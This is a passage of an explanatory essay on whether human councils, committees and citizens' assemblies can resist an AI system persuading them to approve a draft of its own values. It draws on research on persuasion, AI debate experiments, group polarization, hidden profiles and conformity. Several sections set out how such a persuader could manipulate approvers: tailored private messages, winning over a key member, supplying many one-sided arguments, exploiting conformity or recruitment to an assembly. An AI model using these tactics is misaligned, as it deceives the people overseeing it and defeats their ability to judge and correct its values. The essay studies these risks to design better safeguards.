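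Few approvers are likely to reason like this, and doing so wouldn't make them safe. The system could send all three a favourable message almost every time, whatever the quality of the draft. On rare occasions, usually when the draft was good, it could send a favourable message to only two of them. A member's vote would be decisive only on those occasions, so anyone who thought only about decisive votes would approve. If all three did this, every draft would pass. They would do better if they all refused, but no member could make that happen alone. Comparing messages would be a simpler defence, but the members would have to talk to each other.

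Private messages can outperform public ones by much more than in this example. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) constructs a seven-voter election in which private messages always win and public messages never do, because no public message could persuade four of the voters at once.

In other cases, such as equal thresholds with a unanimity rule, there is no gap, and the system gets 60% either way. *Persuading Voters* (2019), a computer science paper that shares its title with Alonso and Câmara's article, reports that Bardhi and Guo studied private persuasion under unanimity and that Arieli and Babichenko established exactly when a public message can match the best private ones. Arieli and Babichenko's model assumes that each person's payoff doesn't depend on what the others choose, so it fits members who vote based on their own message better than members who consider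 whether their vote will be decisive.

### Winning over a key member

These models also assume that looking at the evidence takes no time or effort. But a busy committee member may be happy to let somebody else read thirty pages of it. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus Building*, studied how the sponsor of a proposal could exploit this.

In their model, each member gains *G* if the proposal suits them and loses *L* if it doesn't. The sponsor can give any member a detailed report, and a member who spends *c* on studying it learns whether they would gain or lose. Suppose *G* and *L* are both 1 and *c* is 0.2. Someone who puts their chance of gaining below 20% will refuse without reading the report. Between 20% and 80%, they will read it if they get the chance. If the sponsor doesn't offer it, anyone above 50% will approve without it. Anyone above 80% will approve without reading it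 even if it is offered.

Suppose a nurse and a judge both have to approve a proposal. The nurse puts her chance of gaining from it at 25% and the judge puts his at 15%, and any proposal that suits him also suits her. If the judge were deciding alone, he would refuse. But the sponsor gives the report only to the nurse, who reads it and approves 25% of the time. Her approval raises the judge's estimate of his own chance to 0.15 / 0.25 = 60%, so he approves without reading the report.

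Caillaud and Tirole call this a "persuasion cascade". The proposal passes exactly as often as it would if the nurse decided alone, so the judge's veto adds no protection. The judge also loses in 40% of the cases he approves, although approving is still worth the risk given what he knows.

Someone who is already more than 80% sure makes a poor key member, because they will approve without reading the report and the others will learn nothing from their approval. The key member also needs to have interests in common with the rest. If the nurse's and the judge's interests were unrelated, the sponsor would have to persuade each of them separately. Caillaud and Tirole found that, for a given level of individual support, a sponsor does at least as well when the members' interests are more closely related. A group with diverse interests is therefore harder to sway, but for a different reason than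 in the jury theorem.

A committee of two can approve a proposal more often than one person drawn from the same pool. The working-paper version, *Consensus building* (2007), proves this with an example. Suppose half the candidates would read the report and would gain from the proposal 40% of the time. The other half would refuse to read it but would follow a reader who approved. One person chosen at random approves 20% of the time. Two people chosen at random, each with a veto, approve 30% of the time, because a pair is more likely to include someone who will read the report.

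Those extra approvals aren't all mistakes, since each time someone has read the report and found that the proposal suits them. But the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many people have checked a draft, and the sponsor decides who checks it. An AI system that had worked with every member for months might know whose approval the others would follow. If the nurse and the judge both had to read the report before voting, the proposal would pass only when it suited both of them, so it would pass 15% of the time instead of 25%.

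## Does discussion help people see through a persuader?

The persuader who wrote privately to three members could mislead them only because they didn't talk to each other. Only a bad draft produced messages that disagreed, and members who compared their messages would have caught the disagreement. Private messages work no better than a public one against a group that shares everything.

Real assurances are harder to compare than this, because members have to remember what the system told them and think to mention it. Contradictions would be easier to find if every member could read everyone else's conversations with the system, but someone would still have to read those conversations.

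Discussion can also give members an argument that most of them lack. Suppose each of twelve approvers independently has a 10% chance of noticing what is wrong with a particular clause. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. In a discussion, that person can explain the problem to the others, but she has to speak up and they have to take her seriously.

According to one theory, discussion should help people see through a persuader. In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, not for finding the truth by oneself. People readily collect reasons for what they already believe, and they judge other people's reasons more strictly. De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) explain in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* that this would make one-sidedness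 useful in a group, because each member builds the best case for their own view and the others look for holes in it.

Discussion helps people see through a persuader only if the group's members disagree and share an interest in the truth. In a group that already agrees, nobody looks for flaws in the persuader's argument, and a participant planted to sway the group doesn't care about the truth.

### What people gain from talking to each other

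Some of the clearest evidence that good arguments spread comes from reasoning problems. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier had people solve such problems alone and then in groups. A member with the right answer nearly always convinced the rest, even when she wasn't the most confident. The researchers also gave individuals arguments against their answers. Many accepted an argument for the right answer, but hardly anyone accepted one for a wrong answer.

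That last result looks optimistic, given that Jones and colleagues found people often believed an AI that always argued for the wrong answer. A fluent AI that can answer objections may make a better case for a wrong answer than a short written argument does.

These problems also have answers that one person can demonstrate to another, as do some questions about a draft. For example, if members disagree about whether page nineteen lets the successor override people's stated wishes, someone can read the clause aloud. But the person with the better view on whether the successor *should* have that power may have no way to prove it to the others.

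In Druckman and Nelson's *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), participants read an article about campaign finance reform that emphasised either free speech, which counts against limits on spending, or the influence of special interests, which counts in favour. Some then discussed the issue in groups where everyone had read the same version, and others in groups that mixed readers of both. The article's slant still affected opinions after discussion in the same-version groups, but the effect disappeared in the mixed ones.

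An AI system that gives every approver the same two-page summary puts them in the first kind of group. Tailoring the messages doesn't necessarily put them in the second. The mixed groups had heard arguments for opposing sides, whereas a persuader's private messages can all favor approval, one by appealing to patients' welfare and another to the rule of law. If the messages don't contradict each other, members who compare them may end up with twelve reasons to approve instead of one.

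*Group discussion improves lie detection* (Klein and Epley, 2015) compared how well individuals and groups of three could tell when someone was lying. Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying* describes the four experiments. In two, participants watched ten videos of people making statements and judged which statements were true. A third used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which contestants could win or lose up to about £100,000 by judging whether another contestant was lying. The fourth tested whether discussion itself caused the difference between groups and individuals.

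Discussion made groups better at detecting lies, and combining members' separate opinions didn't produce the same advantage. The advantage was modest. According to *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*, a *Scientific American* article about the research, groups detected lies up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 54% for individuals.

Groups were no better than individuals at recognising true statements, but apparently no worse. This matters for ratification because a group that had only become more suspicious would also have rejected more true statements. The main difficulty in applying the result to an AI's draft is that a summary can mislead without containing a lie.

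### An AI debate with 507 human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests discussion about AI arguments more directly. It tests "debate", a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. Supporters hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

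The researchers recruited people online to judge pairs of statements, one of which was true, about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general subject, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

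Each participant chose a statement and rated their confidence. Most then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, people instead questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

| What participants saw and did | Correct before | Correct after |
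|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI adviser, judged alone | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read an AI debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read an AI debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read an AI debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Discussed a debate they had already read | 63.0% | 62.2% |

(The last row compares answers just before and just after the discussion. The other rows compare answers before and after the AI's arguments.)

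People who read a debate improved by 16 points, mainly because 21% corrected a mistake and only 4% abandoned a right answer. With a single adviser, 20% corrected a mistake and 22.5% abandoned a right answer, so the changes nearly cancelled out. But the debate group had started lower, and with groups of 92 and 80 people, the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be chance. The debate group's final score of 57.6% was also only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

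Participants held the discussion in groups of two to four, in a text chat that lasted three to ten minutes. A researcher opened the conversation, encouraged everyone to contribute and otherwise stayed neutral. The participants didn't have to agree, and each gave a separate answer at the end. Of 127 people, six switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it.

A benefit of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed among so few switches. Group members may also have had very little to tell each other, because the researchers had deliberately picked subjects that most people know nothing about, asked participants not to look anything up, and shown everyone in the group the same debate. Nobody had a private message to compare, and the AI debaters had already supplied the obvious counterarguments. Klein and Epley's groups had all watched the same videos too, but perhaps different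 viewers notice different things about a nervous speaker.

The discussion did make people more confident, from an average of 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale. The single adviser raised confidence more, from 57 to 73, without making people more accurate. Confidence after a debate was a better guide to accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of the answers people rated at least 85 out of 100 were correct, though these made up just over a quarter of all answers. So a council that is more confident after a meeting hasn't necessarily learned anything, and it would be sensible to take a secret vote both before and after the meeting.

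After reading a debate, some participants answered a question about a related matter it hadn't covered. They were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't clearly better than chance. A good debate about one part of a long draft may therefore not help the people approving it judge the other parts.

### How much of the benefit comes from the group?

Majority voting had the better result in the table, a rise of 19 points, but the voters had never met. The researchers formed 72 groups of three afterwards, from people who had separately judged the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted.

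Those 216 people had individually improved by about 13 points, so most of the 19-point rise came from reading both sides. Voting then amplified the improvement, as the jury theorem predicts when the majority goes from wrong to right.

A person deciding alone can also benefit from hearing an opposing case. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views of the disease and half held sceptical ones. They could question the AI systems but did not discuss the claims with each other. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 AI debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with a single AI adviser.

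The average for the single adviser makes it look almost harmless, because the adviser argued for the truth about half the time. The results look very different when they are split according to whether it was right:

| AI arguments | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the truth | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for a falsehood | 230 | 61% | 37% |
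| Two debaters, one on each side | 448 | 63% | 70% |

About half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up after an adviser argued against it. A persuader who wants a bad draft approved will always be in that adviser's position, arguing against the right answer.

Now suppose three people with these accuracies voted independently. If each had heard only the misleading adviser, the majority would be right about 31% of the time, which is worse than one person alone. If each had heard a debate, the majority would be right about 79% of the time. In this example, hearing the opposing case makes the voters reliable enough for a majority vote to help. The head of the company might therefore gain more by appointing a capable critic of the draft than by appointing eleven colleagues who have all heard the same presentation.

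The evidence that debate helps also has limits. Among Rahman and colleagues' participants with sceptical views, debate's advantage over the single adviser was under five points and could have been chance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical tricks shifted 369 judges' verdicts by 8.6 points on average, even though an opponent could reply. In all these debates, one side argued for the truth because the experimenters had told it to. Someone would have to arrange that in a real approval procedure, and it would be unwise to leave it to the system that wrote the draft.

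A group might produce an opposing case without anyone arranging it, because a member disagrees. Discussion could help most in this way, but Carro and colleagues didn't test it. They gave a single one-sided adviser only to individuals. Their discussion groups had all read both sides first, so we can learn little from their lack of improvement about what a group would do after hearing the persuader alone.

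None of the experiments described here tested the same AI persuader on both individuals and discussion groups using a question of values. Carro and colleagues note that earlier debate experiments used one judge at a time and mostly factual questions. The focus on facts makes sense because researchers can't score people's accuracy on a question that has no agreed answer. In clear cases, researchers could solve this problem by planting a flaw and checking whether people notice it.

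The missing experiment needs four conditions, in which people decide either alone or after a discussion, and hear either just the persuader or both the persuader and a critic. If discussion helped only when there was no critic, its main value would be supplying counterarguments, and a lone principal could get most of that protection from a critic. If discussion helped even after a critic had spoken, the case for group approval would be stronger.

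### When members give way to the majority

Discussion after a one-sided presentation could also make matters worse. If the persuader has convinced seven of twelve members, the other five may give way because they are outnumbered. Carro and colleagues studied this in panels of AI judges, where they could control who believed what. They instructed each AI to start from a correct or a mistaken view of the general subject and gave one view a majority of one, so a three-member panel always began split two to one.

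In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority members changed their answers, compared with 5% of majority members.

Requiring panels to reach consensus also reduced their accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came mainly from panels in which most members had started with the correct view, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Panels that discussed without having to agree stayed at about 50%.

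This is not evidence against requiring unanimity for approval. These panels had to settle on one of two answers, so a member who held out kept the group from finishing its task. When a draft needs unanimous approval, a member who holds out settles the matter, because the draft fails. That should reduce the pressure on her to give in, although a chair who keeps the meeting going until everyone agrees could bring it back.

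The mix of members affected whether discussion helped. Seven-member panels drawn from five different AI models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the debate. Panels of seven copies of the same model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. That fall could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of panel was too large for chance to explain.

In the uniform seven-member panels, minority members with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in the diverse panels, where minority members abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The difference between uniform and diverse panels was less clear with three members. Increasing the panel size from three to seven did not reliably change final accuracy, however the panel reached its decision.

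It is unclear how much of this carries over to people. The AI judges argued from an unusual position, because a prompt had told them both to hold their mistaken views and to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. Members of the diverse panels also had different demographic personas as well as different underlying models, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. If the variety of models helped, a nurse, a farmer and a retired judge who all prepared for the meeting by questioning the same AI system might have less of the useful kind of diversity than their backgrounds suggest.

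## When does discussion strengthen what a persuader started?

Once a persuader has made most of a council lean towards a draft, the members' own discussions may strengthen that leaning without further effort from the persuader. *Group polarization* is the tendency of a group, after discussion, to move further in the direction its members already leaned. The word "polarization" more often describes a population that splits into opposing camps, and *Knowledge through social networks* points out that the two meanings often conflict. A group that polarizes in the sense used here usually ends up more united.

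Psychologists discovered the effect by accident. In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. He asked people what odds of success they would require before advising someone to take a risk, such as leaving a secure job for a new company. After discussion, groups accepted worse odds than their members had on average beforehand. Other researchers then found dilemmas on which groups became more cautious, usually because the members had leaned towards caution from the start. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that discussion strengthened political attitudes too. French students who already liked their president liked him more after discussing him, and their low opinion of Americans fell further.

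Polarization can therefore strengthen a council's initial leaning in either direction. Discussion may lead a suspicious council to wrongly reject an AI's values, or lead one that a persuader has made slightly favourable to wrongly approve them.

### New arguments from a lopsided pool

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur thought arguments caused the shift. Members who lean towards a draft mostly know arguments in its favour, so those are the ones they raise, and each member hears some of them for the first time. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, describes this as a skewed "argument pool" in Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019).

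Suppose a persuader talks privately to five members and gives each of them three arguments for a draft, never repeating an argument. All five also know the same objection, so each arrives at the meeting with three arguments for the draft and one against. If they share everything, each leaves with fifteen for and one against.

Suppose each member starts at even odds that the draft is good, each favourable argument multiplies those odds by 1.5, and the objection divides them by 3. Before the meeting, each member knows three favourable arguments and the objection, so the odds are 1.5³ / 3, or about 1.1 to 1, a probability of 53%. Afterwards, each knows 15 favourable arguments and the same objection, so the odds are 1.5¹⁵ / 3, or about 146 to 1, a probability of over 99%.

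Such confidence might be reasonable if five people had found the arguments independently. But if the persuader could have produced fifteen equally good arguments for a bad draft, hearing them should not change the members' view of this one. Only the objection should count, and it would lower the probability to 25%. Members can easily mistake the arguments for independent ones, because an argument sounds like a colleague's own opinion once she has put it in her own words.

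If the persuader had given everyone the same three arguments, the members would have had nothing new to tell each other, so on Burnstein and Vinokur's account, discussion wouldn't have shifted their views.

Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, varied the number and persuasiveness of arguments and found that each affected the shift. A language model can easily supply many passable arguments, so a group may polarize even if none of the arguments is especially good.

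### Keeping up with the group

People may also change their views because they compare themselves with others. Someone who thinks of herself as open to new technology might discover that her colleagues are more enthusiastic than she is. If she wants to keep that self-image, or their good opinion, she has a reason to become more enthusiastic too, even if nobody has given her an argument.

In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), Burnstein and Vinokur argued that arguments alone were enough to explain polarization, without social comparison. They were replying to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought that comparison motivated people to shift and arguments made shifting easier.

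In a 1986 review of 33 independent effects from 21 articles, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes occur. The average correlation with the shift was about 0.75 for arguments and 0.44 for comparison. These correlations measure how reliably each process accompanied a shift in laboratory experiments, so they don't show how many points a council would move. In 2024, *Meta-analysis*, a paper on research methods, still used the choice between the two explanations as an example of an unsettled question.

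Comparison and arguments call for different remedies. Comparison tends to matter more when the question is one of judgement, the group wants harmony and people answer in public. Arguments tend to matter more when the question has a correct answer and people answer privately. A secret ballot should therefore weaken comparison, but members will still remember the arguments they heard. Approving an AI's values involves both kinds of question, since members have to work out what a clause permits and then decide whether they want it.

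A persuader could exploit comparison without arguing for the draft, by telling each member that the others are already keen on it. It could also give the group somebody to disagree with. In experiments by Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), groups became more cautious when they faced a risk-loving rival group and took more risks when they faced a cautious one. An AI system might push a moderate council towards approval in the same way, by describing the draft's critics as people who oppose all technology.

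Just repeating an opinion can strengthen it. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. Members who expressed their views repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members borrowed each other's arguments. So if a meeting opens with everyone explaining in turn why they lean towards yes, their support may harden before anyone raises an objection.

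### Like-minded groups, with and without a moderator

The best-known test with ordinary citizens took place in Colorado in 2005. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people in ten groups, most with six members. Groups from mainly liberal Boulder and mainly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants gave their opinions anonymously, talked for about fifteen minutes while trying to agree on a verdict, and then gave their opinions anonymously again.

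The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The working-paper version by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie also reports that the gap between the two cities grew and that opinions within each group became more alike. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen people who already agreed with each other. A persuader who spoke to every member of a council beforehand might create the same kind of agreement, even if the members had disagreed a week earlier.

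Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. Schkade and Sunstein found a similar pattern among judges on US federal appeals courts, who sit in panels of three. A Republican appointee votes far more conservatively alongside two other Republican appointees than on a panel with at least one Democratic appointee. Democratic appointees likewise vote more liberally when they sit only with each other. Lawyers for both sides argue before these panels, so hearing the opposing case from outside the group may not fully replace having a colleague who disagrees.

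People also underestimate how far discussion has moved them. When Jessica Keating and her colleagues had like-minded groups discuss whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush was the better president, participants remembered their earlier attitudes as closer to their new ones than they had been. This is another reason to take a secret vote before the meeting as well as after it.

Rules and moderators might prevent the shift. In a Finnish experiment, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä sorted people by their views on immigration, then assigned them at random to like-minded or mixed groups (*Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, 2015). Every group had a trained moderator, rules for respectful discussion and the same factual briefing. The like-minded groups didn't polarize. People who opposed immigration became more accepting of it, even when they had talked only to others who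 opposed it.

Because every group had a moderator, the experiment couldn't show whether moderation made the difference. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund tested that more directly in 2019, with like-minded groups discussing the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups that talked freely polarized, while groups with a facilitator and discussion rules did not.

This is encouraging, but no persuader had prepared the participants in either Finnish experiment. A moderator can make sure that everybody speaks and that somebody asks for objections. But if a persuader has supplied nearly all the group's arguments, the quiet members may have no objections to offer, and a neutral moderator isn't supposed to invent any. The factual briefing may have mattered as much as the rules. If so, whoever writes it has a lot of power over the result.

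### The warning that only one member holds

Members may share too many of the persuader's arguments with each other, and they may also fail to mention the one fact that counts against the draft.

In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. One candidate was clearly the best, with eight good qualities and four bad ones. When every student received all the information, 83% of groups chose him. In another version, each student learned all four of his bad qualities but only two of his good ones, and no two students in a group learned the same good ones. Together the students still knew all eight good qualities, but only 24% of groups chose him.

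Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because a group can see the right answer only by combining what its members separately know. Groups tend not to do this, since members talk mostly about what they all know, and many have already settled on a choice by the time a new fact comes up.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more shared than unshared information, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up more of their unshared information made better decisions. Whether they met in person or communicated by computer made no difference.

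Part of the problem is probability. Suppose each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. If *n* members know it, the chance that it comes up is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. In a council of twelve, a fact that everyone knows has a 99% chance of coming up, while a warning that only one member found has a 30% chance.

The persuader's fifteen arguments face the same obstacle, since each belongs to one member, but there are many more of them. If a member has a 30% chance of hearing each of the other members' twelve arguments, she can expect to hear 3.6 new ones, for a total of 6.6 in favour, including her own three. Poor sharing therefore weakens the persuader's case but rarely removes it, whereas a single warning usually goes unheard.

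One remedy is to give members different jobs and tell everyone who has which job. If the council knows that one member has studied the override powers and another the rules on honesty, it can ask each of them for a report. A member with a warning then doesn't have to judge whether it is important enough to interrupt a friendly meeting. Having members submit written objections before they meet would have a similar effect, and would also show how many people had found the same problem.

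### Staying silent and giving way

Even a member who knows her warning matters may keep quiet. *The Influence of Group Psychology on Network Cluster Behavior*, a study of college students' online behaviour, describes how people who believe most others agree with them join in boldly, while those who believe they are in the minority may stay silent or conform. Their silence makes the majority look larger, which discourages the next person with doubts.

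Others may speak but give up their own view. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several people who were working for Asch give the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the wrong answer about 37% of the time, although the right one was obvious. When one other person answered correctly, they went along only about a quarter as often. They also conformed much less when they could write their answers privately.

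The effect of a single ally is a strong argument against appointing only one official critic. Members are much more likely to voice a doubt if they know before the meeting that someone else shares it. If the group held a secret vote beforehand and the chair announced the result, a member who thought she was alone might learn that four others had also voted no. But if she learned that all eleven of her colleagues had voted yes, she might be even less willing to speak.

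Researchers have recently looked for similar pressures in groups of AI agents. The results are evidence about AI systems, not people, but they matter if approvers send AI delegates to read and discuss a draft for them.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one AI model made a decision after reading the opinions of five others. The researchers secretly told some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. Most of the deciding models stayed fairly accurate with one or two such opponents, but their accuracy dropped sharply with three. When all five argued for the wrong answer, the accuracy of one deciding model, Gemma 3 12B, fell below 10%. Accuracy also fell further when the opponents wrote longer arguments or were more capable models.

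The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are well behind current systems, although a reasoning model was also vulnerable. "Conformity" may not be the right word for what happened, either. As the jury theorem implies, a model that takes five opinions to be independent has good reason to follow a majority of three. Its mistake would then be failing to suspect a common source, like the council that counts fifteen arguments from one persuader as fifteen separate reasons.

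Conformity and polarization can also work against each other. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) simulated group discussion among AI agents and added rules for how they should respond to each other. Only pressure to conform had an established effect, reducing the group's shift by 0.23 points on the opinion scale. A rule that made agents more receptive to unfamiliar arguments changed the shift by 0.19 points, but that result was too uncertain to rely on. Conformity draws members towards the group's current position, so it can restrain those who want to adopt a more extreme view as well as those who want to return to their earlier one.

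A persuader's ally in the group may be an accommodating member rather than an assertive one. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models in Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them and vote them out. The werewolves won 18 of 40 games when played by models with a more accommodating style, and 4 of 40 when played by more assertive models. Other players' roles changed at the same time, so the werewolves' style may not explain the whole difference. Twenty further games, each with one human player, gave broadly similar results, but that is too few to say much about people.

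### What decides the direction

A group whose members disagree at the start behaves very differently from the Colorado groups. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, Vinokur and Burnstein formed groups out of two subgroups with opposing views (*Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, 1978). If comparison drove the shift, each subgroup should have moved further towards its own side, but the subgroups moved much closer together. The usual polarization still appeared, but it was small compared with this convergence. Opinions also converged more on less popular topics, presumably because members had more new arguments to hear. Few people have spent much time on the details of an AI's values, so discussion could have a large effect on a council, in whichever direction its members' arguments favour.

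A varied council helps only if its members disagree about the draft, and they may not once the persuader has given each of them a different reason to approve it. To benefit from its members' differences, the council would have to record their opinions before the persuader reached them, or bring in members the persuader hadn't reached.

The number of arguments on each side depends on how easy that side is to argue, as well as on who is in the room. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports a study of over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 members in total. After discussion, juries awarded more money than their median member had favoured beforehand. The paper attributes this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that the case for a higher award was easier to make than the case for a lower one. Ratification may have a similar asymmetry, but it is hard to guess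 which side it would favour. The benefits of a new system are often concrete and its dangers speculative, which helps the case for approval, but members also don't want to be responsible for ignoring a warning, which helps the case against. Trial discussions of drafts that no persuader had influenced would show which way councils tend to move on their own.

*Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) gives another reason to run such trials. Neither standard explanation can readily predict what a particular group will do, even when all its members lean the same way and the conditions for polarization are in place. In 1999 Noah Friedkin compared groups whose members communicated through different networks and found hardly any polarization.

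Secret votes help less than Asch's results might suggest. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) stress that the second set of opinions in Colorado became more extreme and more alike even though members gave them anonymously. By then, members seem to have believed what they had said in the meeting. A secret ballot protects people who still disagree, so it is most useful before the discussion, when there are more of them. Sia and colleagues (2002) studied anonymity during the discussion itself and found that online groups whose members couldn't identify each other produced more new arguments, engaged in more one-upmanship, and polarized more than groups that met in person.

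Pressure to agree can make a group look more extreme than its members are. Suppose five people rate a draft 7, 7, 7, 3 and 1 out of 10, an average of 5. If they have to settle on one number, the three who agree will probably get their way, and the group will report a 7 even though nobody has changed their mind. *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014) describes a line of research that attributes most polarization to this kind of majority rule. If a chair asks for a joint statement, it would leave out the 3 and the 1. Similarly, the demand for consensus in Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges led many minority members to change their answers. If each member instead submits a separate score with a reason, the others can read why somebody gave the draft a 1 before the final vote.

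## What protection do citizens' assemblies and referendums add?

Someone has to choose the members of a council, write what they read and run their meetings, and a persuader could use any of those jobs to influence the verdict. Citizens' assemblies have rules to prevent this. A lottery picks the members, people with opposing views check the briefing, members question experts, moderators run small groups, and every member votes. A government can then hold a referendum on the result, so a persuader who has won over the assembly still has to win over the public.

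### How a persuader could get round each stage

A lottery makes it hard to plant members in a citizens' assembly. If a persuader controls 1,000 people in a city of a million and the organisers draw 100 names, the assembly will include an average of 0.1 people the persuader controls.

Most people invited to a citizens' assembly decline, and those who accept may be unusual. If half the public distrusts a new AI system, and 2% of them accept an invitation compared with 4% of everyone else, only a third of the volunteers will be distrustful. Organisers usually balance volunteers by age, sex and region, but this corrects the problem only if distrust varies with those traits. Otherwise, they would also have to ask volunteers about their attitudes to AI.

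Recruiters can also break the rules. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly lost seven members in 2018 because a recruiter for the polling firm RED C had found them through acquaintances instead of knocking on doors. They had joined after the assembly voted on abortion, so they didn't affect those votes. Once the lottery is over, a persuader who learns the members' names needs to reach only 100 people.

A balanced briefing is meant to prevent the lopsided pool of arguments that makes groups polarize. How well it does this depends on who appoints the committee that checks it. If a company filled that committee with people from its safety and product teams, the members might argue about every paragraph and still all want the launch to go ahead.

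Members of a citizens' assembly can ask experts about anything the briefing left out, such as a clause deep in the full document, if they have noticed it. But the organisers usually choose the experts, and Alonso and Câmara's model implies that a drafter would do best with a reviewer who looked reasonably independent.

In the small groups, a moderator can stop confident members from doing all the talking. But the moderator also decides when to end discussion of a subject, and often which points to report to the full assembly.

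A secret vote protects members who still disagree, but the way the question is written can limit their choices. If they can only vote yes or no on a whole thirty-page document, members who object to one page have to accept it to get the rest. Voting clause by clause would avoid this, but members might approve clauses that don't fit together.

### America in One Room

A *deliberative poll*, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, surveys a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion. Unlike members of most assemblies, participants aren't asked to agree on anything. They fill in confidential questionnaires, and the researchers compare the answers.

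The best-known American example, America in One Room, brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. The briefing gave arguments for and against 47 proposals, and specialists with opposing views had checked it. Moderators were trained to hide their own opinions. A comparison group of 844 people answered the same survey questions without a briefing or discussions.

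Republicans and Democrats had been far apart on 26 of the proposals. They moved closer together on 22 of these, and the comparison group barely changed. Some of the shifts were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
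| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Supporters of deliberation find this encouraging, but it also means that a weekend of briefing and discussion can change many people's minds. A slanted briefing might have moved participants just as far in the wrong direction.

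The results don't rule out a slant. On immigration, Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats' position. This may be because they heard good arguments for the first time, or because the materials or the other participants favoured that side. On the economy, several left-wing proposals lost support, which counts against a consistent left-wing bias.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. This is some evidence that participants don't just follow the crowd. But a persuader can supply well-reasoned arguments for one side and leave out those against it.

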